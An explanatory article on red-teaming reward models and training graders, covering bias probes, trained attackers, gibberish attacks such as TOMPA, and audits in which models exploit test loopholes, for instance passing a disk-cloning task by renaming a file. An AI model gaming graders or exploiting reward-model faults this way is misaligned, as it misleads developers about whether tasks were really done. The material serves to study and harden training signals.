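# Adversarial red-teaming of reward models and policies, and the need for expert evaluators

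## Reward models, policies and what red-teaming them means

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which it fails. For a language model, the two main targets are the policy and the reward model. The policy is the model that people use, and researchers call it that because it amounts to a rule for choosing a response to any prompt. The reward model is a second model whose scores steered the policy's training. Training can turn an error in those scores into persistent behavior in the policy, so developers have reason to test both models.

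### How preference training works

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, so a model at that stage will often continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard remedy in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples until it can follow instructions. They then ask raters which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

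The method predates the chatbots that made it famous. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the one they preferred. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine written responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Developers ask for comparisons because people can usually compare two answers more easily and reliably than they can score one.

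To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one response scores 5 and another scores 3, the gap is 2 and the sigmoid gives 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the first response is 88%. Scores of 105 and 103 also give 88%, and two equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the gaps match the raters' choices. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual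 choice. At a gap of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picked the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if the rater picked the other.

A score is therefore a prediction about raters, not an absolute measure of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that developers should check a reward model by the downstream behaviour it produces as well as by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training.

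Raters also make mistakes. They may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The 2017 work allowed for error by assuming that a rater errs with some constant probability, however obvious the choice. Such random errors matter less as comparisons accumulate. But a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for length, is systematic, and the reward model learns it more exactly with further comparisons from the same raters. Modelling can introduce other faults. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* lists misspecification (a reward model of the wrong form to express what people want) and misgeneralisation (wrong scores on new kinds of response), along with ambiguous preferences.

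A policy may train on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards from a variety of sources, chosen to account for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Reward sources other than learned reward models, such as sets of software tests, are graders, and they have errors too.

### Why optimisation seeks out errors

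Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every thousand responses correctly and gives the other one a wildly inflated score. It would do very well on a test set. Best-of-n sampling has the policy write n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With a thousand responses, the chance that at least one has an inflated score is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and an inflated response would be chosen over the correctly scored ones. Reinforcement learning also favors inflated responses, but its effect builds up over training. Each update makes the kinds of responses that just scored well more likely, so a fault that was rare in the policy's early responses can become common in later ones.

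A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be a poor training target. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the top reward model on a public benchmark scored gibberish higher than reference answers from GPT-5.

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Over-optimisation describes a pattern over the course of training, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or declines. A policy can hack its reward on some prompts while its responses still improve on average, so the two terms are not synonyms, although some authors treat them as such. Lambert also separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. An over-optimised policy does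 get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect, which researchers had often seen but seldom quantified. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

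Some of that gap arises because selecting for high scores also selects for noise. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected amount by which a response exceeds average quality is the amount by which it exceeds the average score, multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better in quality. This kind of noise makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but it cannot make the policy worse, since expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues note that the fall they observed needs some further cause, either noise with a different distribution or another kind of mismatch between score and quality. Red teams have the most to gain from finding errors that cause such a fall, because further training on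 them can make the policy worse.

Developers can limit the damage by penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, as InstructGPT's developers did, but the penalty does not fix the reward model. In the 2022 experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, though other settings might have given a different result.

More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement over the starting policy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from that policy, given as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Once log M is smaller than K, allowing more drift brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation. Their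 experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a five-hundredfold increase that raises √log M by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes, however, that whoever collects the comparisons picks the pairs without any information about the true rewards. They leave adaptive collection to future work. Red-teaming a reward model is a form of adaptive collection, since the tester looks for pairs that the model gets wrong. Red-teaming may well improve a reward model faster than the formula allows, but how much faster is an open question.

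### Red-teaming, benchmarking and rating

The term "red-teaming" comes from security practice. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which participants tried to anticipate threats by thinking as the Soviet adversary would. Two 2022 studies set the pattern for language models. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write test questions for another and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models in conversation and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

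Red-teaming differs from ordinary use in that the tester is trying to make the system fail. *STAR* (2024) uses the term for any method that probes a system adversarially to learn how it fails, a definition borrowed from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Red-teaming a policy means looking for a prompt or situation that draws a bad response, while red-teaming a reward model means looking for a response that receives an undeserved score.

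A benchmark puts a fixed list of known questions to every model and reports an average, whereas a red-team tester can choose each question in light of the last answer, and a single reproducible failure counts as a result. The two methods can give different results for the same safety measure. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found, using fixed prompts, that showing a model 14 sample conversations of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made its output markedly less toxic. When Ganguli and colleagues had people test the models, the prompted model was about as easy to draw harmful output from as the plain one. They suggest the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation.

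Rating is also a separate job from testing, because a rater judges the responses shown and doesn't choose what to elicit. One person can do both, as the Anthropic crowdworkers did when they attacked a model and, at every turn, marked the more harmful of two responses. Those marks became training data for a reward model, so the attacks on one generation of policies helped shape the reward for the next.

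### Finding a failure and recognising it

Discovering a failure takes two steps. A tester must get the system to produce it, and then a person or program must recognize it as a failure. Either step can be the harder one.

Perez and colleagues split red-teaming into separate steps, in which one model generates questions, the chatbot answers them, and a classifier labels the answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 replies that the classifier labelled offensive, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. The search had become very good at reaching one failure mode, which is different from uncovering many. At every setting, the procedure left out any failure that the classifier had labelled harmless. The researchers warn that a flawed classifier can miss failure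 modes altogether.

The gibberish that a leading reward model scored above the reference answers was hard to find, but anybody can see that it deserves no reward. Random strings of tokens scored far below the reference answers, so chance was very unlikely to turup such high-scoring gibberish, and finding it took a directed search. Failures like this suit automation well because, once the search finds them, there is little doubt that they are failures.

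A crowdworker can request dangerous knowledge in one line, such as how to make a drug or a bomb, but judging whether the reply would actually help someone do it takes a chemist or a weapons specialist. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had the knowledge to judge. Agreement was weak even across attacks in general. Three reviewers rated how far each attack had succeeded in a sample of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The reviewers and the original tester together reached 0.32 on a five-point rating scale. The best figure was 0.55, for the reviewers alone on a yes-or-no rating.

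The researchers saw no attacks in the same dataset that asked for harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on Python code. They think that more domain experts among the testers might have supplied some. Expertise can matter for choosing what to test as well as for judging the models' responses.

Red-teaming results depend on how harm is recognized, and this is clearest when different methods judge the same responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran one automated attack against two fairly small open models and judged the 1,040 responses for harm with eight automated methods, including word matching, safety classifiers and LLM judges (language models that classify another model's response). The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that a method counted as successful, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on method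 and model. The older model appeared more vulnerable under one classifier and the newer model under another, although only the second difference remained significant after statistical correction. A human annotator found little difference between the two models.

All eight methods agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had marked as real attack successes. The labels came from a single annotator, one of the researchers, and Wan and colleagues do not present them as ground truth.

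More human judgement is not enough by itself. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on offline evaluations and user tests, which looked good. A written rule helps only to the extent that the person applying it can check the facts. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible.

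## Searching for bad responses that a reward model scores highly

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, so anyone who can submit text and see the score can look for responses that score higher than they deserve. The methods differ mainly in where the candidate responses come from. Some use responses from a benchmark. Testers who suspect a particular bias write their own pairs of responses. The most thorough methods use a second model to write responses, guided by the reward model's scores.

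### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is the easiest check to run, because it needs only the reward model's scores on a fixed list of responses. RewardBench 2, which several of the studies below use, gives the reward model a prompt, one response labelled as better and one or more labelled as worse, and counts the item as correct if the better response scores highest. This is enough to identify weak models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured 26% for a reward model from 2023 and 89% for the model at the top of the leaderboard. The benchmark separates the best models less well, since the top five score within about five percentage points of each other.

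A high benchmark score is also weak evidence of how a reward model will hold up as a training target, because a benchmark contains only the kinds of response its compilers thought to include. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a new version of a reward model with added examples of responses that had fooled the old one. Policies trained against the new version stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as conventionally trained policies. Yet the reward model's score on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Zhang and colleagues also found gibberish that fooled the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2.

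### Probes for known biases

To probe a reward model, researchers change a response in one way that should not affect its quality, then compare the model's scores for the two versions. Fein and colleagues probed five reward models this way. Three are Skywork models trained with the same method from different language models, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

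To test for length bias, the researchers had the reward model compare correct and wrong answers to school maths problems, both around 180 words long. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words and repeated the test. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. To test for overconfidence, they added a phrase of doubt to correct answers and measured how far accuracy fell. To test for sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the reward model then preferred it, using only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

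| Reward model | Chooses correct answer, normal length | Chooses correct answer, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
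| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance on answers of normal length, so its 84% on padded answers reflects a preference for length rather than skill at maths. Developers curated the four newer models' training data to remove this preference but overcorrected, so padding a correct answer now makes these models more likely to choose the wrong one. A tester who checked only for a preference for long answers would have passed all four.

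Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. That correlation alone would be misleading, because the better responses there may just be longer. Distinguishing a length bias from sound judgement requires controlled pairs that hold correctness fixed.

Hedging lowered every model's accuracy, by 22.6 points on average. On multiple-choice maths questions, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one in about 73% of cases. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain even when it is wrong.

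The models rank the correct answer first when the user expresses no opinion, so the sycophancy figures should all be zero. Even the best model deferred to the user on nearly a quarter of questions.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they believe nobody had described in reward models before. The first is sensitivity to answer order. When they moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question from A through to D, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from under one point, for the leading model on general knowledge, to nearly 28 points, for DeBERTa on maths. The second is sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they computed how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated that figure with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1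 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in reward rankings.

The style result is weaker evidence than the others. The study did not test the same content in two models' styles, so a correlation may partly reflect real differences in quality. Unlike the other four probes, which need only the reward model's scores, the style measurement also needs each language model's token probabilities, so the study could not cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

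Repair needs deeper access. Before a reward model computes its score, it turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its activation h. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1, which gave them a direction p associated with length. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p

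which removes whatever part of the activation lies along p, and let the model compute its score from the remainder. With this correction, the Allen Institute model chose the padded correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. A similar correction for hedging brought the average penalty close to zero in all five models. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than one percentage point in either case, so the benchmark barely reflected the presence or absence of these biases.

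The same correction did not work for sycophancy. On maths questions, it raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model accepted wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model would otherwise get wrong, the correction also cut the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%. Users are often right, so agreement with the user carries useful information as well as bias, and a single direction cannot separate the two.

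A measurable bias can do little harm in some uses. When the reward model picked the best of 64 maths answers, the length correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Reinforcement learning might magnify the same bias over many updates, but Fein and colleagues did not study what policies learn from these models.

Probes are easy to run and their results are easy to interpret, but they only find biases that somebody thought to look for. They also depend on knowing that the two versions of a response are equally good. In school maths this can be checked against an answer key, but in a medical answer, deleting an expression of doubt may change the quality of the advice, and a clinician has to judge whether it has.

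### Finding biases that nobody listed

Some researchers now use language models to list surface patterns that a target model may be relying on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model batches of unlabeled examples and ask for such patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their program tests which patterns are associated with which labels and keeps a pattern only if the association reappears in held-out data. It then edits the pattern out of individual texts, preserving the meaning, and checks whether the target model's prediction changes.

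Ravuru and Srivastava built the method for text classifiers, and they ran only the first half of it on RewardBench 2, without a reward model. They found many shortcuts in the benchmark. In the safety subset, the odds of one label were 161 times as high with an apologetic refusal as without one. Length and formatting distinguished rejected responses in another subset, and an instructional opening predicted the label in the maths subset. A reward model could therefore earn part of its benchmark score without judging what a response claims.

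It is still unknown whether any reward model relies on such patterns, and the study's results on classifiers show why the method needs its second step, testing patterns by editing. On two datasets of positive and negative opinions, 20 patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers had enough data to test 13 of them by editing, and the classifier relied on none of those 13. The method also misses anything that a line of code cannot express, such as a bias towards a topic or a tone. In one subset of RewardBench 2, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that they cannot tell whether the subset is free of shortcuts or has shortcuts their patterns cannot describe.

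*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two responses that the reward model has ranked and list behaviours that might explain the difference in their scores. To test each explanation, another language model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores the edited versions. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed. The method needs no access to the target reward model beyond its scores, but it requires a great many rewrites.

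For one target, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed the two-way test, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without the extra training and 21% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the best explainer's explanations still failed, so a tester should treat each one as a hypothesis until the edits confirm it.

The researchers then applied the explainer to 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering, six candidate biases remained:

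- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or prestigious vocabulary
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding related uses that the user did not ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last item seems to conflict with the audit by Fein and colleagues, in which expressions of doubt lowered scores. This may be because the two studies used different reward models. But a vague "not sure" also differs from a numerical range, and a tester who treated both as "uncertainty" could have averaged a penalty with a bonus and found no effect.

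The two-way test establishes that a behaviour changes the score, but not whether it should. He and colleagues used a language model to help pick out behaviours that looked unrelated to quality, which is probably safe for a behaviour like padding. But a range of uncertainty may add nothing to one answer and be the most useful line in another, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which.

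To repair the reward models, He and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to display one of the biases, kept the preferred responses unchanged, and trained on the new pairs. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7% on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised its score to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training itself. On JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, most of the gain came from the targeted data. The model's score rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with that data, but only to 70.1% with ordinary data. General accuracy on a third benchmark fell by about one point.

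He and colleagues contrast their trained explainer with *Automatically finding reward model biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), in which language models propose biases and test them over repeated rounds. Both approaches are limited to biases that the proposing language model can put into words, and both study only ordinary model-written responses.

### Training an attacker

A trained attacker produces responses that ordinary models would rarely write. It is hard to specify what the attacker should look for, because rewarding it only for high scores may yield excellent responses that deserve those scores. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, avoids this problem by adding a second reward model and searching for responses on which the two disagree.

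Call the target's score R₁ and the second model's score R₂, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, set a threshold T(x) equal to the average target score of an ordinary model's responses. The attacker writes a response y and receives the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

where C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. So the attacker must first get past the target, and after that it earns most by scoring badly with the second model. Reinforcement learning does the rest.

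The weight λ is well above 1. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 2 with the target and 1 with the second model earns 2 − 10 = −8, while one that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model earns 1 + 30 = 31. Without the heavy weight, the attacker could earn reward from good responses that both models score highly but differently. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

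The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack counted as a success if the reward model scored the attacker's response above another response but a judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

| Target reward model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success rate, Llama 405B as judge |
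|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training a policy on the target's score alone, for three times the optimal number of steps, fooled the targets in only 18–24% of cases, as judged by humans. The attacker evidently found faults that ordinary over-optimisation mostly misses, at least in runs of that length.

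Each reward model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. These responses are obviously poor, yet Llama 405B agreed with human judgments on only a fraction of the attacks against the 70B model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. If so, an automated success rate understates the problem.

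To fix the reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses, labelled as worse, with above-average ordinary responses, labelled as better, and added the pairs to the training data. The attack was reliable enough that they didn't use human labels. They then trained a new reward model, attacked it again, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds the attack stopped working, though this shows only that one kind of attacker no longer succeeds. Better evidence is that policies never trained to attack could be usefully trained for longer. The benefit was mostly stability, since the best quality a policy reached improved only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, possibly because the attacker's responses were too similar.

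The procedure took 672 GPU-hours on A100s, three times as much as conventional training. It mainly misses responses that both reward models wrongly score highly, because the attacker is rewarded only when the two models disagree. All five reward models in the audit by Fein and colleagues gave lower scores to hedged answers, so this kind of attacker would have received little reward for finding falsely confident ones. The same applies to any error that reward models inherit from a shared group of raters.

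### Steering a response as it is written

Training an attacker takes more compute than searching for these responses while a language model writes. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes one such search, called REFORM. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. At each step, REFORM takes the few most probable tokens, has the reward model score the unfinished response with each one added, and picks the token that best serves the search.

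To find bad responses with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang first train a model on reversed preference data, so that it tends to write responses people would reject. Then, at each step, they choose the token v that gives the largest value of

r(x, y + v) + α log π(v)

where y is the response so far, r is the reward model's score, π(v) is the writing model's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. The writing model keeps the response bad while the choice of tokens pushes the score up. Running the search the other way, with a well-trained model and the lowest-scoring tokens, produces good responses that the reward model underrates. Few other methods look for those, although a policy will learn to avoid good behaviour that goes unrewarded.

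The search needs the reward model's scores and the writing model's token probabilities, but no trained attacker or list of suspected biases. It relies on scores for unfinished responses, which are only a rough guide because reward models learn to score complete ones. It also assumes that responses from a model trained on good behaviour are good, rather than having a person check each one. In the evaluation, a language model, Gemini, checked this assumption. In a specialist field, an expert would need to confirm it, and Pathmanathan and Huang note that developers could add a round of human labelling.

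REFORM found more underrated good responses than either random alterations or prompts built around a list of attributes. But it had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad responses, the kind that training is most likely to exploit, and the simpler methods also found these.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) repair a reward model using the 5% of training pairs that it ranks most confidently. Their method, REFORM, generates variants of these pairs and keeps those that reverse the ranking. They add these variants to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the model. To test it, they had another language model alter responses by padding them, repeating or capitalising harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. REFORM had not generated these alterations, so they are closer to held-out attacks than the results of rerunning the same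 search would be. The paper reports that robustness improved by 35–45% on average across models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

### Searching outside natural language

Every method described so far produces nearly readable text, because the models that write it have learned to produce readable text. Zhang and colleagues removed that constraint with an attack called TOMPA. A language model writes a response as usual, and a fixed substitution then swaps its tokens for others, which turns the text into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise the score. The attack doesn't require a second reward model or access to the target's internals.

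Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They tried two substitutions. One decodes the attacker's token IDs with the reward model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary at random.

| Responses | Mean score | Share that outscore the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
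| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, different vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the smaller gap in the table, 33.64 − 17.48 = 16.16, implies that a rater would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish only about once in ten million comparisons, so the reward model is extremely confident in a wrong ranking.

The row for random tokens rules out the explanation that the model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. But a tester who tried only random tokens would have recorded an attack success rate of zero and wrongly concluded that the model copes with gibberish.

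The 100% success rate covers 800 responses, all from one attacker trained with one substitution, and even the lowest-scoring of the eight responses to a prompt averaged +42.78. The rate therefore measures how dependably the attacker exploits what it found, not how many other weaknesses exist. Because success is measured against GPT-5's score rather than a person's opinion, the rate is evidence of failure only because the responses are plainly worthless. If the responses were fluent, a judge would have to assess their quality before the same statistic could show failure.

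Zhang and colleagues ran their attack without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so sceptics can object that real training would never produce such gibberish. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows that this depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the policy came to produce one fixed string of 1,000 tokens, each of which the starting model would have chosen with probability 1 in 10,000. The drift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be 1,000 × ln(10,000), or about 9,200. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy would lose 92 points for a gain of about 26 over GPT-5's answers, so training would not favour the gibberish. With a weight of 0.001, it would lose only about 9 points and still come out well ahead.

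Even then, the policy would have to produce the gibberish by chance before training could reinforce it. TOMPA's substitution makes the attacker's output nonsense from the first step, whereas an ordinary policy starts with fluent text and would have to pass through a lot of low-scoring nonsense to reach gibberish that scores highly. The result is therefore weak evidence that normal training will end in gibberish.

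High scores for bad responses matter more when no penalty keeps the responses close to those of a starting model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate responses after deployment. No such penalty limits the text that people submit to these systems.

The objection also affects how testers should rank what they find. A policy needs to drift very little to stop hedging or to agree with the user more often, and reward models give higher scores for both. Training can therefore reach the faults that the cheapest probes expose much more easily than it can reach the most spectacular failures. A developer with little money would do better to start with those probes.

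### When the reward model passes

A trained policy can behave badly even when a search of the reward model finds no problems. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case in which the reward models had no keyword-level bias but still amplified the bias because the biased responses were better written.

Suppose a policy recommends a particular brand in 20% of its responses, and those responses happen to be the best written. The reward model scores only the quality of the writing. If it picks the better of two responses, the brand appears in 36% of the winners (1 − 0.8²). If it picks the best of four, the brand appears in 59%. Each reinforcement learning update would also tend to make the brand more common. A tester who swapped the brand name for another would see no change in the score and would correctly conclude that the reward model does not favor the brand.

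The fault arises because the brand tends to appear in the policy's better-written responses. Every method in this section would struggle to find it, because each one tests the reward model on responses that don't come from the policy. Testers would have to test the reward model and the policy together by sampling responses from the policy before training, looking for unwanted content that tends to appear in high-scoring responses, and checking the policy again after training.

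## Checking test-based graders and training environments for loopholes

Much current training takes its reward from graders instead of a learned reward model. Common graders include software tests for code, programs that compare a maths answer with a known one, and language models that apply a written rubric to open-ended work. An environment consists of a task, a grader, and the tools a model may use on the task, such as a command line. A loophole is a way to pass the grader without doing the task.

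*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that required writing a script to clone a disk image. The grader checked only that a second file existed with identical contents, so a model passed by giving the original file a second name.

Test-based graders make systematic errors, like a bias that raters share, even though they look more objective than a reward model. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it on every attempt, which *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes as a standing reward for that program.

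### Auditing before training

In an audit before training, strong models first try to pass the grader without doing the task. The auditor confirms that each apparent exploit is real, someone repairs the grader, and the auditor then checks that honest solutions still pass.

Zeng and colleagues began with 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts, without showing them the graders' code. The models passed 4,848 times, and an LLM judge classed 3,632 of those passes as hacks. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks had at least one hack.

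The researchers then checked 49 of the affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, the false-alarm rate is probably below about 6%. The hand check covered only environments where the judge had reported a hack, so it does not measure how many hacks the judge missed.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) confirms exploits by running them. The main audit, first published in June 2026 and since corrected, covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each bug comes with a reference fix. Rajan counts a patch as an exploit only if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix on at least one trial input.

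Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those, every passing patch was the reference fix, so 11 tasks (22.4%) had a loophole. The first version of the audit had counted all 14. This mistake is easy to make because a model told to cheat may solve the task anyway. When Rajan hid the reference fix from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

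The stronger attacker also found more loopholes. It exploited 57.8% of tasks on average over three runs when it could see part of the reference fix, and 32.0% when it could not. An exploit rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

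Repairs were harder to get right. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix, so they would have penalised correct work. In one run, an LLM judge reported that 7 of 8 faulty tasks were now sound, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Zeng and colleagues automated the repairs and added more safeguards. They first moved each grader into a separate sandbox that receives only copies of the model's output files, so the model could not tamper with the grader directly. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacked the grader with access to its code and patched any weakness it had exploited. Each patch had to pass a review, and the patched grader had to accept a set of known honest solutions. A fresh attempt, made without hints, also had to solve the task under the patched grader. The next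 attack then targeted the patched grader, and the process repeated for up to 15 rounds.

Stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs then tested the result. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the shares of attempts that succeeded were:

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate sandbox only | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
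| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary attempt at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The third row points to a risk in training. A policy normally cannot read the grader's code, but over thousands of attempts it can learn by trial and error much of what the grader checks.

The last row matters as much as the others, because a grader that rejected everything would have no loopholes. When the researchers removed their checks on patches, the success rate of attacks with the code in view fell to 57.5%, but ordinary attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. In one task, a proposed patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new legitimate one, so testing only the stored solutions would have missed the error.

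Before the repairs, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without help across three collections of environments. Afterwards, all three of its attempts to exploit 201 of them failed. Some of the 201 probably still have loopholes, because an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

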